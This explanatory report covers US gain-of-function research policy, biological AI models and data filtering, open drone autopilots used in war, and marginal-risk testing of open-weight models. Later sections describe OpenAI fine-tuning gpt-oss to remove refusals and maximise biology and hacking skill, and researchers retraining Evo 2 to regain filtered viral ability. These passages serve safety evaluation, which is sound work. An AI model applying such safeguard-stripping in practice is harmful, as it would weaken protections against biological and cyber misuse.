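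| December 2017 | Lifted the pause and required a higher-level review | Enhanced pathogens that might cause a pandemic |
| May 2024 | Combined and widened its policies, due to start on 6 May 2025 | Dual-use research, and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential |
| May 2025 | Ordered a suspension and a new policy | "Dangerous gain-of-function research" |
| July 2026 | Banned federal funding | Work on any biological agent that might have one of seven outcomes and seriously harm society |

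The 2013 conditions required researchers to show that the virus could arise in nature, that the question mattered to public health, and that no safer method would answer it. Epstein considers the first condition the most important. If a virus would never have appeared naturally, making it creates a danger without helping anyone prepare for a natural outbreak.

Another condition was that the researchers expected to share their results broadly. Under the 2013 rules, the government should not fund a project whose results would be too dangerous to share. In the H5N1 dispute, by contrast, NIH had funded the work and only later considered whether it should be published.

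The 2014 pause followed accidents at some of the country's best laboratories. Government scientists had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved enhanced viruses, but it was reasonable to worry that the same laboratories could make similar mistakes with them.

The Cambridge Working Group wanted researchers to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits. A rival group, Scientists for Science, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do the work safely and that such assessments were hard to make because results were often unexpected.

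Like the 1974 letter, the 2014 pause came with a condition for ending it, in this case a new policy. Writing that policy took more than three years and involved two international symposia, a contractor's risk study and new advice from the NSABB. The pause allowed exceptions only for research urgently necessary for public health or national security.

The 2024 policy was meant to unify the scattered rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter control, gave it an A minus in a *New York Times* article (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024) and found it clearer than the old guidance. Epstein was less satisfied because the policy had dropped the condition that a virus could plausibly arise in nature.

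On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a new policy and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. That June, NIH ended its support for such research in countries it considered hostile or poorly supervised and suspended its support for the rest, according to the University of Maine. By September, the order's deadlines had passed and no new rules had appeared, according to the magazine Reason (2025).

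The new policy finally appeared in July 2026, replacing the 2024 policy and the earlier documents from 2012, 2014 and 2017. It bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. A project that might become such research can receive funding only after a single independent body has reviewed it and concluded that it does not meet the definition.

The policy gave agencies until 18 October to set up that body and until 17 November to issue guidance, although another passage sets the guidance deadline at 16 January 2027. The 2025 suspension continues until both are in place. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the flagged projects as paused.

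The ban covers only federal money. A university that receives such money must also look for risky work funded from other sources and report it every year, but a wholly private laboratory is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. The government would need further legal powers to stop private research. Separate laws on handling dangerous pathogens and on exports still apply to everyone.

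The policy is much less strict about publication. Journals "should consider" extra review for worrying papers, and authors must describe their precautions if a journal asks. Universities must avoid releasing information that would compromise national security. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), an official summary, adds that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research.

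### Objections to vague categories

Some scientists who object to the 2026 policy want strict controls. Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 version, said the ways the new one could be applied "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the government meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that it would prefer funding for safer laboratories and better training to a ban (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

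The suspension shows some of what a broad category can include. About half of the 40 projects officials paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) ("Why the new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are disputed"). Critics pointed out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Officials also stopped some antibody studies not directly related to modifying a pathogen.

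Universities had complained about vagueness before. In October 2024 Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop with 45 biosafety officers, researchers and administrators on the policy then due to take effect. The participants supported its aims but could not tell which projects it covered. One said that people in charge of applying the rules "literally don't know how to apply this". Others expected two universities to read the same text and reach opposite decisions. Because the participants were invited, the workshop cannot show how common these problems were, but the participants were the people who would have had to carry out the policy.

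Precise lists can miss new pathogens. The 2013 rules named only H5N1, and within weeks Chinese authorities reported deaths from another bird flu, H7N9. The US government had to extend the rules to cover it that August. The 2026 policy drops the list of agents so that the rules don't have to be changed for each new pathogen.

Whether a broad category is worth its false alarms depends on what happens to the projects it flags. In an invented example, 1,000 proposals include five dangerous ones. A short list of viruses flags three of the five, along with 10 harmless projects. A broad description flags all five, along with 100 harmless projects. The broad description finds two more dangerous projects but raises 90 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if missing a dangerous project is more than 45 times as bad as flagging a harmless one.

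A field can use a broad description of risky projects to trigger a review, but it needs a much more exact one to ban them. A possible pandemic easily justifies the broad description if flagging a project means a 90-day review, which is the target in the 2026 policy. The justification is much less clear if flagging means that a useful tuberculosis study never happens.

Under the 2026 policy, research that has a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes loses its funding, while research with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one goes to review. In both cases the possible harm to society must also be serious. But the policy doesn't define a substantial risk, so the new review body will have to decide case by case what counts as one. Its annual public reports could eventually make the distinction clearer by showing which projects it turned down.

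### Evo 2 and ESM3

Biologists now also release AI models, usually openly. The models are trained on genetic sequences or protein structures and can predict the effects of mutations or propose new molecules. Many come from universities, and journals usually expect authors to share code, so a developer needs a reason to hold something back. Two well-known developers withheld part of the training data but still released a model.

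Evo 2 is a model of DNA that the Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, released with NVIDIA and several universities in February 2025. The team trained it on more than 9 trillion letters of genetic code from across the living world, and published the weights, code and training data. They excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from the training data because a model trained on them might help someone design a dangerous virus. The team reported that Evo 2 performed poorly on these viruses, as intended.

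The start-up EvolutionaryScale had made a similar choice in June 2024 with ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. The largest had 98 billion parameters, but the company published the weights of a version with 1.4 billion, for non-commercial use only. It left viral sequences, and proteins from a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, out of that version's training data. It also disabled prompts about viruses and toxins. Customers could use the larger models through the company's service. The filtering fits a concern about safety, but withholding the larger models also let the company sell access to them.

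Filtering makes a model less useful to scientists who design vaccines, because they need models that work well on viruses. It also gives only limited protection, since the missing sequences are mostly in public databases and anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Black and colleagues tried this with Evo 2 in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) and recovered some of the missing ability, although on one of the more worrying tasks the retrained model did only a little better than guessing. Filtering therefore makes misuse harder, because it requires data, computing power and some skill in machine learning that the unfiltered model would not, but it does not make an open-weight model permanently safe.

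Such models have also become more capable. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using Evo models to design complete viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked. These viruses cannot infect people and may help doctors treat antibiotic-resistant infections. Still, a field has more reason to review its release habits when its models can design working viruses of any kind than when they can only label genes.

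### How common are safeguards?

Few developers of biological AI models have taken even the precautions used for Evo 2 and ESM3. The research group Epoch AI surveyed 375 such models and found safeguards against misuse, such as excluded data or limits on access, in only 3%, or about 11 models.

Most of the models may not need safeguards. A small program that predicts whether an enzyme will survive in washing powder, for example, doesn't need them. We would have to know how many of the models are dangerous to judge from that figure whether developers have been careless.

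The research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, came closer to answering that question in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They rated 57 of the most advanced tools, from several branches of biology, on how much each could contribute to misuse. Thirteen of them, or 23%, received the highest rating, and eight of those 13 were fully open.

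If the ratings are right, developers in this field do not reliably become more cautious as their tools become more dangerous. But the ratings are based on expert judgement rather than trials with would-be attackers. They also measure what a tool can do rather than how much risk it adds. A person with a good design still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill to make anything from it.

The two surveys cover different sets of tools, so their results cannot be combined directly. But developers could sensibly start a review with the eight high-rated open tools. Eight is few enough to examine closely, and demanding safeguards from all 375 would mostly burden people whose work is harmless.

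### AlphaFold 3 and commercial reasons

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models predict the shapes of proteins, which helps scientists understand diseases and find drugs. The company released AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021. Later that year its parent, Alphabet, announced a drug-discovery company called Isomorphic Labs. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth almost $3 billion.

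DeepMind and Isomorphic presented AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* that May. It could also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs, which made it much more valuable to a drug company. This time they described the method but did not release the code or weights. Scientists could use a free website for non-commercial work, which limited daily use and the choice of molecules.

One stated reason for restricting access was commercial. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli told *Nature*'s news team that the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. DeepMind had also consulted more than 50 experts about the model's risks and benefits, including its biosecurity implications.

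Hundreds of scientists signed a letter objecting that reviewers and readers could not check the results, and that *Nature* had ignored its own policy on sharing code. The journal answered that companies do much of the world's research and often publish none of it, so publishing the paper without the code was better than not publishing it. DeepMind then promised to release the model for academic use within six months.

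Google DeepMind released the code for AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but academics had to apply for the weights. Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had already released similar models by then. Within days, researchers at MIT released another, Boltz-1, which companies could use freely.

DeepMind's release conditions fit a commercial motive better than a concern about weapons. A ban on commercial use keeps out rival drug companies, which are unlikely to make weapons, but does little to stop a malicious academic. Requiring people to apply for the weights gives some protection, but less since others published comparable models without that requirement. Withholding the model delayed wide access to this kind of tool by only a few months.

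The Evo 2 team's decision to leave out viruses is better evidence of concern about safety, because it made the model less useful without protecting any sales.

### Does review at publication come too late?

In 2012, while deciding about two finished papers on H5N1, the NSABB concluded that people should identify dual-use problems early in the research rather than when a manuscript is ready. By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses existed, Fouchier had described his result at a conference, and editors and reviewers had read the details. The board could still limit who learned the methods, but it could do nothing about the risk of a virus escaping.

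Early review also gives researchers more choices. A scientist who has not started an experiment can pick a safer virus or a different method and lose little. After years of work, the scientist's career depends on publishing the paper. The journal is also under pressure to decide quickly, because rivals may be close to repeating the result.

But early reviewers know less because they must judge what an experiment might produce, and the results often surprise researchers, as Scientists for Science argued. The Australian mouse virus would probably have looked harmless in a proposal. Later review also helped in the H5N1 case, where the board changed its mind partly because the authors had clarified what their viruses could do. To deal with surprises, the 2026 policy requires scientists to keep checking their work. If a project appears to meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop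 at once and report it within 24 hours.

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to early review is deciding what training data to use, because that is the last point at which a developer can easily prevent the model from learning something. A check just before release also matters more for a model than for a paper, because people can use a model as soon as it is released. Developers of general language models already test for biological risks before release, but many academic groups have no comparable routine for specialised models.

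US policy leaves most of this to the developers. The 2026 ban does not cover purely computational work, even when scientists use it to design new biological agents, unless a foreign institution or person of concern is involved. The rules apply once someone proposes to make the agent. That is sensible for a university whose staff will do the laboratory work, because its review committee will review that next step. It offers no protection when a model is public and the person using it is not seeking a grant. The gap will matter more if attack outpaces defence in biology, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued. So far, the White House has promised only a group of officials to monitor progress where AI and biology meet.

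A 2026 proposal in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, would move the decision earlier still. It would leave most biological data open and restrict a small part, mainly new measurements that connect a virus's genetic sequence to dangerous traits such as how easily it spreads. Approved researchers could still use the restricted data in secure computing facilities, a kind of access that nobody could arrange for the H5N1 papers. Developers of open models could not train on the data by accident. The restrictions would have to start before laboratories collect the data, because nobody can now restrict the sequences already in public databases.

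## What happened when open drone software became useful in war?

The hobbyists who wrote open flight software for drones had no body to take their concerns to, whereas biologists worried about an experiment could go to a funder, a journal or an advisory board. For years the hobbyists had little reason to want one. Then militants and soldiers began using the software in war, and the projects kept publishing it. One project forbade its developers to help arm drones, and another eventually began work on a military standard. Neither seems to have formally reviewed whether to keep releasing its code.

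### From hobby projects to shared infrastructure

A small drone with four propellers would tip over almost at once without an autopilot, which is a program running on a small circuit board. The program reads motion sensors many times a second, estimates how far the drone is tilting, compares that with what the pilot wants, and changes the speed of each motor. More elaborate autopilots also work out where the drone is, usually by satellite navigation, and can fly a whole route without a pilot. The program does the same job whether the drone carries a camera, a parcel or a bomb.

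Chris Anderson, a technology journalist, started ArduPilot at home in about 2007. Lorenz Meier started PX4 at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, according to Dronecode (2026), the non-profit foundation that now looks after it. Betaflight came from people who race small drones while watching the view from an onboard camera. ArduPilot has since spread well beyond drones to helicopters, aeroplanes, ground vehicles and submarines, according to the project. Volunteers and paid developers write its code.

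Meier also created MAVLink, a common set of messages that drones and ground stations exchange. ArduPilot and PX4 both use it, so the free ground-station program QGroundControl can work with either. By August 2026 ArduPilot was claiming more than a million vehicles on its home page, according to *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026). The Robot Operating System (ROS) plays a similar part in robotics more broadly. It supplies the routine software most robots need, so a laboratory or start-up can begin with the part that interests it.

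### From militants to armies

The Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, was an early military user of cheap drones. It relied heavily on shop-bought models with closed software. In 2017 their Chinese manufacturer, DJI, added large parts of both countries to the no-fly zones programmed into its drones. Righetti and Boulanin report that armed groups in the region had also used open programs such as QGroundControl, and had found ways to counter no-fly zones. A developer of closed software can at least attempt such a restriction, whereas any competent user could delete it from an open autopilot.

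In Ukraine the main users were soldiers and manufacturers defending their country against Russia's invasion. Ukrainian companies widely use Betaflight in one-way attack drones, according to Righetti and Boulanin. ArduPilot became famous on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine's security service, the SBU, used it in a drone attack on Russian bombers at their airfields. The SBU had smuggled more than 100 small drones across the border, according to It's FOSS's *This Open Source Software Was Used in Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia*. It targeted five airbases but caused damage at only four, because the munitions meant for the fifth exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

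Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) reported that the drones relied on ArduPilot for navigation, but cautioned that the full details were not yet known. Anderson seemed to have no doubt, writing under footage of the attack, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago," as quoted in 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. That article put the damage at a third of Russia's long-range bombers, close to Ukraine's own claim, but US officials gave lower estimates.

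It is less clear how much difference the free software made. The SBU said it had prepared for more than a year, and a state agency with that much time could probably have bought or written an autopilot. If so, ArduPilot saved the agency money and effort but was not necessary for the attack. A militant group with a few capable amateurs gains more from a finished, documented program, because it would struggle to write one itself.

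Western armed forces came to open software through procurement. ROS-M, a military version of ROS, supports the development of military robots. After Congress barred the US government from buying Chinese drones, officials turned to open-source software to fill the gap, according to Auterion's *The U.S. Government Standardizes on PX4*. Auterion, Meier's company, sells drone software to governments, so it had reason to stress its own role.

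In May 2026 Meier published a draft of MAVLink-M, an open military extension of MAVLink, and Dronecode formed a working group to run it. Companies had begun adding private extensions, and Dronecode warned in its *MAVLink-M Work Group Announcement* (2026) that these would split the field into incompatible versions. According to Dronecode's *Kicking Off the New MAVLink Military Working Group in Washington, D.C*, the group's early list of subjects included targeting. Dronecode promised the same open licence and public code as for its civilian projects. By the end of July, engineers from 14 companies, several of them direct competitors, had completed seven working integrations; Dronecode's *Drone Industry Rallies Behind MAVLink-Military* (2026) gives the list. In October Dronecode held a "Defense Edition" of its Amsterdam meetup.

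So military money made this part of the field more open, whereas several developers of language models closed their best work once they could sell it. The difference comes from what the companies sell. A firm that sells aircraft, equipment and support loses little by sharing a message format, and it saves the cost of connecting its products to everyone else's. Betker's suggestion that hardware manufacturers should pay for open models relies on the same incentive.

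### Righetti and Boulanin's account of the risk

Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin studies military AI at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They treat these cases as evidence that open robotics already makes it easier for states and armed groups to build robotic weapons. They don't regard all military use as misuse, but they are troubled that roboticists' work can be used in ways they never intended and that the profession has hardly discussed this.

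In their analysis, the likelihood of misuse depends mainly on how mature the work is and how much expertise someone needs to reuse it. The subject and the form of release also matter. Research on swarms is more useful to an attacker than research on surgical robots. Even an expert may be unable to use code released without tests or documentation, while a polished package aimed at the public may require no expertise. Drone flight software is at high risk of misuse on all these counts, and because it lets a machine travel, it can also cause harm on a larger scale than a misused surgical robot.

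Severity depends on who or what would suffer, how widely and how often, and whether the release would cause the harm directly or only through a chain of later events. In the example Righetti and Boulanin give, an assessor rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them:

$$\text{risk} = \text{likelihood} \times \text{severity}.$$

A score of 3 or less may need no action, while the highest scores call for drastic measures. The group can then accept the risk, avoid it by not publishing, reduce it, or pass it on by alerting colleagues or a government. It should also weigh the benefits of release and consult both the people who might be harmed and those who might gain.

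The multiplication leaves out marginal risk. An open autopilot rated 3 for likelihood and 2 for severity scores 6 whether it is the first such program in the world or the tenth, although the tenth gives an attacker very little new capability. By the time ArduPilot's developers were worrying about weapons, people could already download PX4 and Betaflight, so the developers could not have learned from a high score whether withholding their next version would achieve anything.

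Righetti and Boulanin expect the danger to grow with general robot models. A model that works with many kinds of body and sensor leaves less engineering for the user to do, which makes it increasingly "misuse-ready". This is still partly a forecast, since π0, for example, needed hours of demonstrations for each new task. But people are also connecting general models to the older open software. The paper that recorded ArduPilot's million vehicles presents an interface through which any language model can command drones that use MAVLink.

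Other robot policy researchers share the concern about timing. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, find that rules written for industrial robots and self-driving cars leave large gaps, and they expect open resources from companies such as Physical Intelligence to speed up progress. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, think robots will do more good than harm in most settings, but they want governments to start building institutions now because it will probably be too late once very capable robots arrive. They mainly fear that an enemy will hijack robots that other people own. Their preferred remedies, such as secure design and more specialised machines, would do little to stop someone from building a weapon with free code.

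Robotics has no guidance of its own for this problem. Preprint servers in biology and medicine screen papers for dangerous material before posting them, but the server that most roboticists use has no comparable check. Righetti and Boulanin argue in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that harm from misused robotics is probably more likely than harm from misused nuclear or biological research, because it takes far fewer resources. They seem right about likelihood, but the worst case from a home-made drone is much less severe than a pandemic, so rules as strict as those for pathogens would be hard to justify on likelihood alone.

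Their roadmap has four parts.

| Part | What Righetti and Boulanin propose | Who could begin |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Teach dual use and security within ordinary robotics courses, and train the teachers first | Lecturers and universities |
| Incentives | Make risk assessment a condition of some grants, count it as a contribution in peer review, and give awards for it | Funders, journals and professional societies |
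| Moderation | Screen high-risk papers, ask users of some code to identify themselves and state their purpose, and keep a record of real misuse | Professional societies |
| Red lines | Agree which uses are unacceptable and write them into licences or terms of use | Individual laboratories and companies, then the whole field |

Because education and awards need little agreement, they are the easiest measures to start but the least likely to stop anyone determined. Screening and gated access could do more, but Righetti and Boulanin admit that companies or governments might use them as an excuse to close research, so the field would need clear rules first. They call indiscriminate closing "a very damaging response". They also expect that agreeing on red lines will be difficult. States have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and remain deeply divided.

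Keeping a record of real misuse is the most promising item for the effort it would take. Nobody in robotics systematically records which open programs are used in which conflicts, so each project learns about its own case from the news. A record would also help to settle how much armed groups depend on open software, since the current evidence is only scattered examples.

### Why nobody had to decide

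OpenAI had to decide whether to publish GPT-2 because it alone had the finished model. ArduPilot and PX4 grew through small changes by many people. A change that steadies a drone in wind helps a farmer as much as a soldier, so no single version was obviously the dangerous one.

No one person could have stopped the releases. Dronecode's projects have more than 15,000 contributors, according to Roche's *Community Update*. A maintainer who became alarmed could argue or resign, but the others already had the code and the right to keep developing it.

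Cheap parts mattered more than software. Righetti and Boulanin call the falling price of commercial drones the main reason soldiers could adapt them. The Hugging Face essay argues that because hardware is hard to build, safety rules belong at physical bottlenecks, and it gives the example of companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening works when a few suppliers sell something unusual. Small drones use motors, batteries, cameras and radios that many factories make for harmless products, so a supplier has no unusual order to notice. The essay's argument is stronger for humanoid robots, which are still expensive and hard to build, at least until they become as cheap and ordinary as small drones.

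The law did not force a decision either. US export rules cover many drones and the software for them, but generally not software that anyone can download. According to eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text as it stood on 13 August 2026, unclassified software falls outside the Commerce Department's export rules once it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. (Separate State Department rules deal with software for weapons on the US munitions list.)

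Some published encryption software is an exception and stays under the Commerce Department's rules, a remnant of the controls that cryptographers fought in the 1990s. The rules also cover certain files for making guns if someone posts them online in a form "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or similar machine. A court order delayed the transfer of gun files to these rules, so people had to treat them as munitions data until 26 May 2021, according to the Federal Register (2021).

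The exception for gun files shows that a government can narrow the exemption when a publication takes almost no skill to use. A similar exception for autopilots would be hard to make, because a gun file is only good for making a gun, while autopilots are used far more often for crop surveys than for attacks. Restricting the software would mostly burden the surveyors.

The exemption also means that releasing code to everyone, including people a project is worried about, involves less paperwork than releasing it only to vetted users. The exemption covers only code that is available without restriction, so a project that vetted its users would be subject to the export rules and might need a licence to share its code with some foreign users.

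US officials have been loosening export controls on drones. In August 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, raised the flight time at which national security controls apply to certain drones from 30 minutes to three hours. It removed the matching controls on software and technology for drones below the new limit, but kept controls on military users and uses. *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, explains that foreign suppliers now sell items the rules had treated as sensitive, and that the government wanted to help American manufacturers compete. The government loosened controls on encryption in the 1990s for much the same reasons, though encryption is mainly defensive, unlike drones.

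### What codes and pledges can do

ArduPilot's developers responded with a code of conduct, adopted on 2 January 2018 (ArduPilot, 2018). Under it, they must not knowingly support or facilitate the arming of vehicles that use the software. They must try to understand the purpose of work they are asked to do if they have reason to suspect it involves a weapon. They may not design, test or use armed systems running ArduPilot, even in their own time. Maintainers can reject a contribution or ban the person who made it. In 2026 the project extended the rule to AI coding assistants, instructing them never to generate code that supports weaponisation.

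These rules apply to people who join the team or want the project to accept their code, but not to someone who downloads ArduPilot and changes a private copy. The project's licence lets people run the program for any purpose and forbids anyone who passes it on from adding restrictions. PX4's licence is even more permissive. A new licence banning military use, which Righetti and Boulanin suggest for some work, would apply only to future versions and would not be open source by the usual definition.

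In a forum thread titled *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, an ArduPilot developer recalled the team's vote against weapons and acknowledged that people had used the software as a weapon in many conflicts. "We cannot do much other than not supporting them and not advertise them," the developer wrote, adding that there could be little difference between such uses and search-and-rescue equipment. Another participant had become selective about whom to help. A third pointed out that people were also using the software to defend civilians. In the last message, someone asked for the thread to be closed because it was turning into a list of ways to use the software as a weapon.

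Refusing help has some value, because drone software that is free to download can still be hard to configure, and few people know it well. A small group may badly need that help, but an army can hire its own engineers, and since 2026 a military manufacturer has been able to get support from the working group at Dronecode.

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, Clearpath Robotics, ANYbotics and Open Robotics pledged in a letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. Open Robotics, which maintains ROS, said on Robohub that the letter put into writing a policy it had followed since it began. Righetti and Boulanin consider the letter very narrow. It concerned mobile general-purpose robots, and its signatories said they did not object to existing technologies that countries use to defend themselves. Signatories who break the pledge face no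 penalty beyond embarrassment, and Open Robotics has conceded that its licences can hardly limit what people do with ROS.

A seller of hardware has more control than a publisher of code, because it can turn down an order. Holybro's *Code of Conduct* rules out selling its flight-control equipment for weapons or military drones, or to anyone in Russia. Skydio, an American drone maker, promises not to put weapons on its drones, though it sells to governments. Both promises are useful, but a buyer can lie about the purpose or go through a reseller. If one supplier refuses, other companies sell similar boards that run the same free software.

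### The same software in other hands

Most people who use these programs have nothing to do with war. ArduPilot's developers support search-and-rescue equipment. Oceanographers also use ArduPilot. *Bristlemouth MAVLink Integration* describes an uncrewed boat, due to launch in 2026, that carries ocean sensors and communicates through MAVLink. Dronecode profiles DeltaQuad, a Dutch manufacturer that grew out of the PX4 community. DeltaQuad sells one aircraft in several versions for work ranging from military reconnaissance to mapping, farming and public safety.

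That range makes it difficult to separate a civilian release from a military one. Farmers and armies need the same thing from the software, which is steady flight along a planned route. A project could refuse to add features with no peaceful purpose, as ArduPilot does, but the underlying code would still serve both.

Even the military use is not clearly a harm. Righetti and Boulanin accept that cheap drones and open software helped Ukrainians defend their country, and many people would count that among the benefits of open release. If the projects had closed their code in, say, 2015, smaller countries and volunteers would have lost the most, since large armies already had their own autopilots. But Russian soldiers and groups that attack civilians can download the same programs, and a project that publishes to everyone cannot limit its help to the side it supports.

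Whether the release did more good than harm therefore depends partly on how one judges particular wars, which no technical assessment can settle. It also depends on what substitutes were available. If Ukraine and the Islamic State would both have managed with closed commercial drones, the open projects changed the outcome less than their critics or admirers tend to assume.

### What the projects could have noticed

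The projects had warning well before the June 2025 strikes on the airfields. By January 2018, militants had already fought with small drones in Iraq and Syria, and ArduPilot's developers had written a rule against weapons. But the projects had only prepared to control their own members' conduct, and the code of conduct did not address releasing the software.

Reviewers in 2018 might well have recommended continuing to release the software openly, because there were already too many copies and rival programs for closing it to accomplish much. But they could have asked narrower questions, such as whether any planned feature would help attackers far more than other users, who should investigate reports of misuse, and what the project would do if armies began asking for changes. In 2026, Dronecode answered the last question by welcoming such requests. That may have been reasonable, and its members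 had commercial reasons for doing so.

The better opportunity to reconsider open release came earlier, while the programs were improving fastest. The developers could see from their own work that an inexpensive board could now fly a route unaided, that people without engineering training could set it up, and that the same code ran on aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. They announced each achievement with pride, and together these advances meant that an armed group no longer needed an aerospace engineer. Watching revenue would not have helped, because volunteers gave the software away and most of the defence contracts came after soldiers had shown what it could do.

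## Can tests show that open release has become too risky?

The drone projects watched their software improve, but none seems to have measured what a new version would add to an attacker's abilities. Some language model developers and governments now run such tests. The tests are fairly good at showing that a weak model is far from dangerous, and they have identified open-weight models that can break into poorly defended computers. They are much less helpful for deciding whether a release slightly better than the last one is too risky.

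### How a marginal-risk assessment works

An assessor first chooses a threat, meaning who might do what with the model. The threat has to be specific enough to test, such as "a small criminal group with some programming skill tries to break into a company's network" rather than "cyberattacks". Zhang suggests describing the attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Developers would write this description down before testing, as medical researchers register the plan for a trial, so that others could interpret and compare the results.

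Next, the assessor sets a baseline, which is what the group could do with other models and ordinary hacking tools if the new model were not released. The assessor then measures what the group could do with the new model. The marginal risk is the difference between the two.

Because other people can change a released model, Tse and colleagues recommend judging it by the most a well-resourced group could get it to do. Such a group can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which people with no special skill can then download.

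Suppose, with invented numbers, that the criminal group succeeds 10% of the time with existing tools and 12% of the time with the new model. The release appears to add 2 percentage points. If somebody retrains the new model and the group then succeeds 15% of the time, the release appears to add 5 points. But people can also retrain the older models, and if doing so raises the baseline to 13%, the release adds only 2 points. An assessor who retrains only the new model will therefore overstate the marginal risk.

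Nobody can run an experiment with real criminals to measure how much a model would help them. Trials that compare people working with and without a model come closest, but they are slow and expensive. Most assessors rely on automated tests in which the model works alone, and treat its score as a rough guide to the risk.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran an unusually thorough assessment before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually report how often a model refuses harmful requests. That rate describes the model as released, which an attacker can then modify.

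The OpenAI team therefore attacked its own model. It imagined a skilled group that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The team first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model noticeably less capable. It then trained one version, which had a web browser, to do as well as possible in biology, and another to do as well as possible in hacking.

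OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

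To answer the first question, the team compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The biology version scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking version did worse than o3 on every test. Extra training on 264 hacking puzzles made little difference, and the model achieved nothing on simulated networks without hints from the testers. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching open-source code in private might tolerate that many failures, but someone trying to stay hidden on a company's live network probably couldn't.

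For the second question, the team used models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as the baseline. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored about as well as gpt-oss did without a browser. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High, and the company released it.

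OpenAI had altered only its own model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimated what the rival models could do in the worst case, which means they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. That error made the test stricter, but it was also more lenient in other ways because the training data were limited, the supporting software was simple, and the team did not put back the hazardous material it had filtered out of the original training data. Even so, a model that made no progress on a simulated network without hints was clearly a long way from carrying out a serious attack by itself, and modest errors would not change that conclusion.

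### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

Developers of closed models reach most new abilities first, so the time open-weight models take to catch up matters to everyone who has to defend a computer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of the lag in these abilities, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

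AISI tested two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways. It first gave them 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

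The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. A successful attack took 32 steps, starting after the attacker had gained access, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

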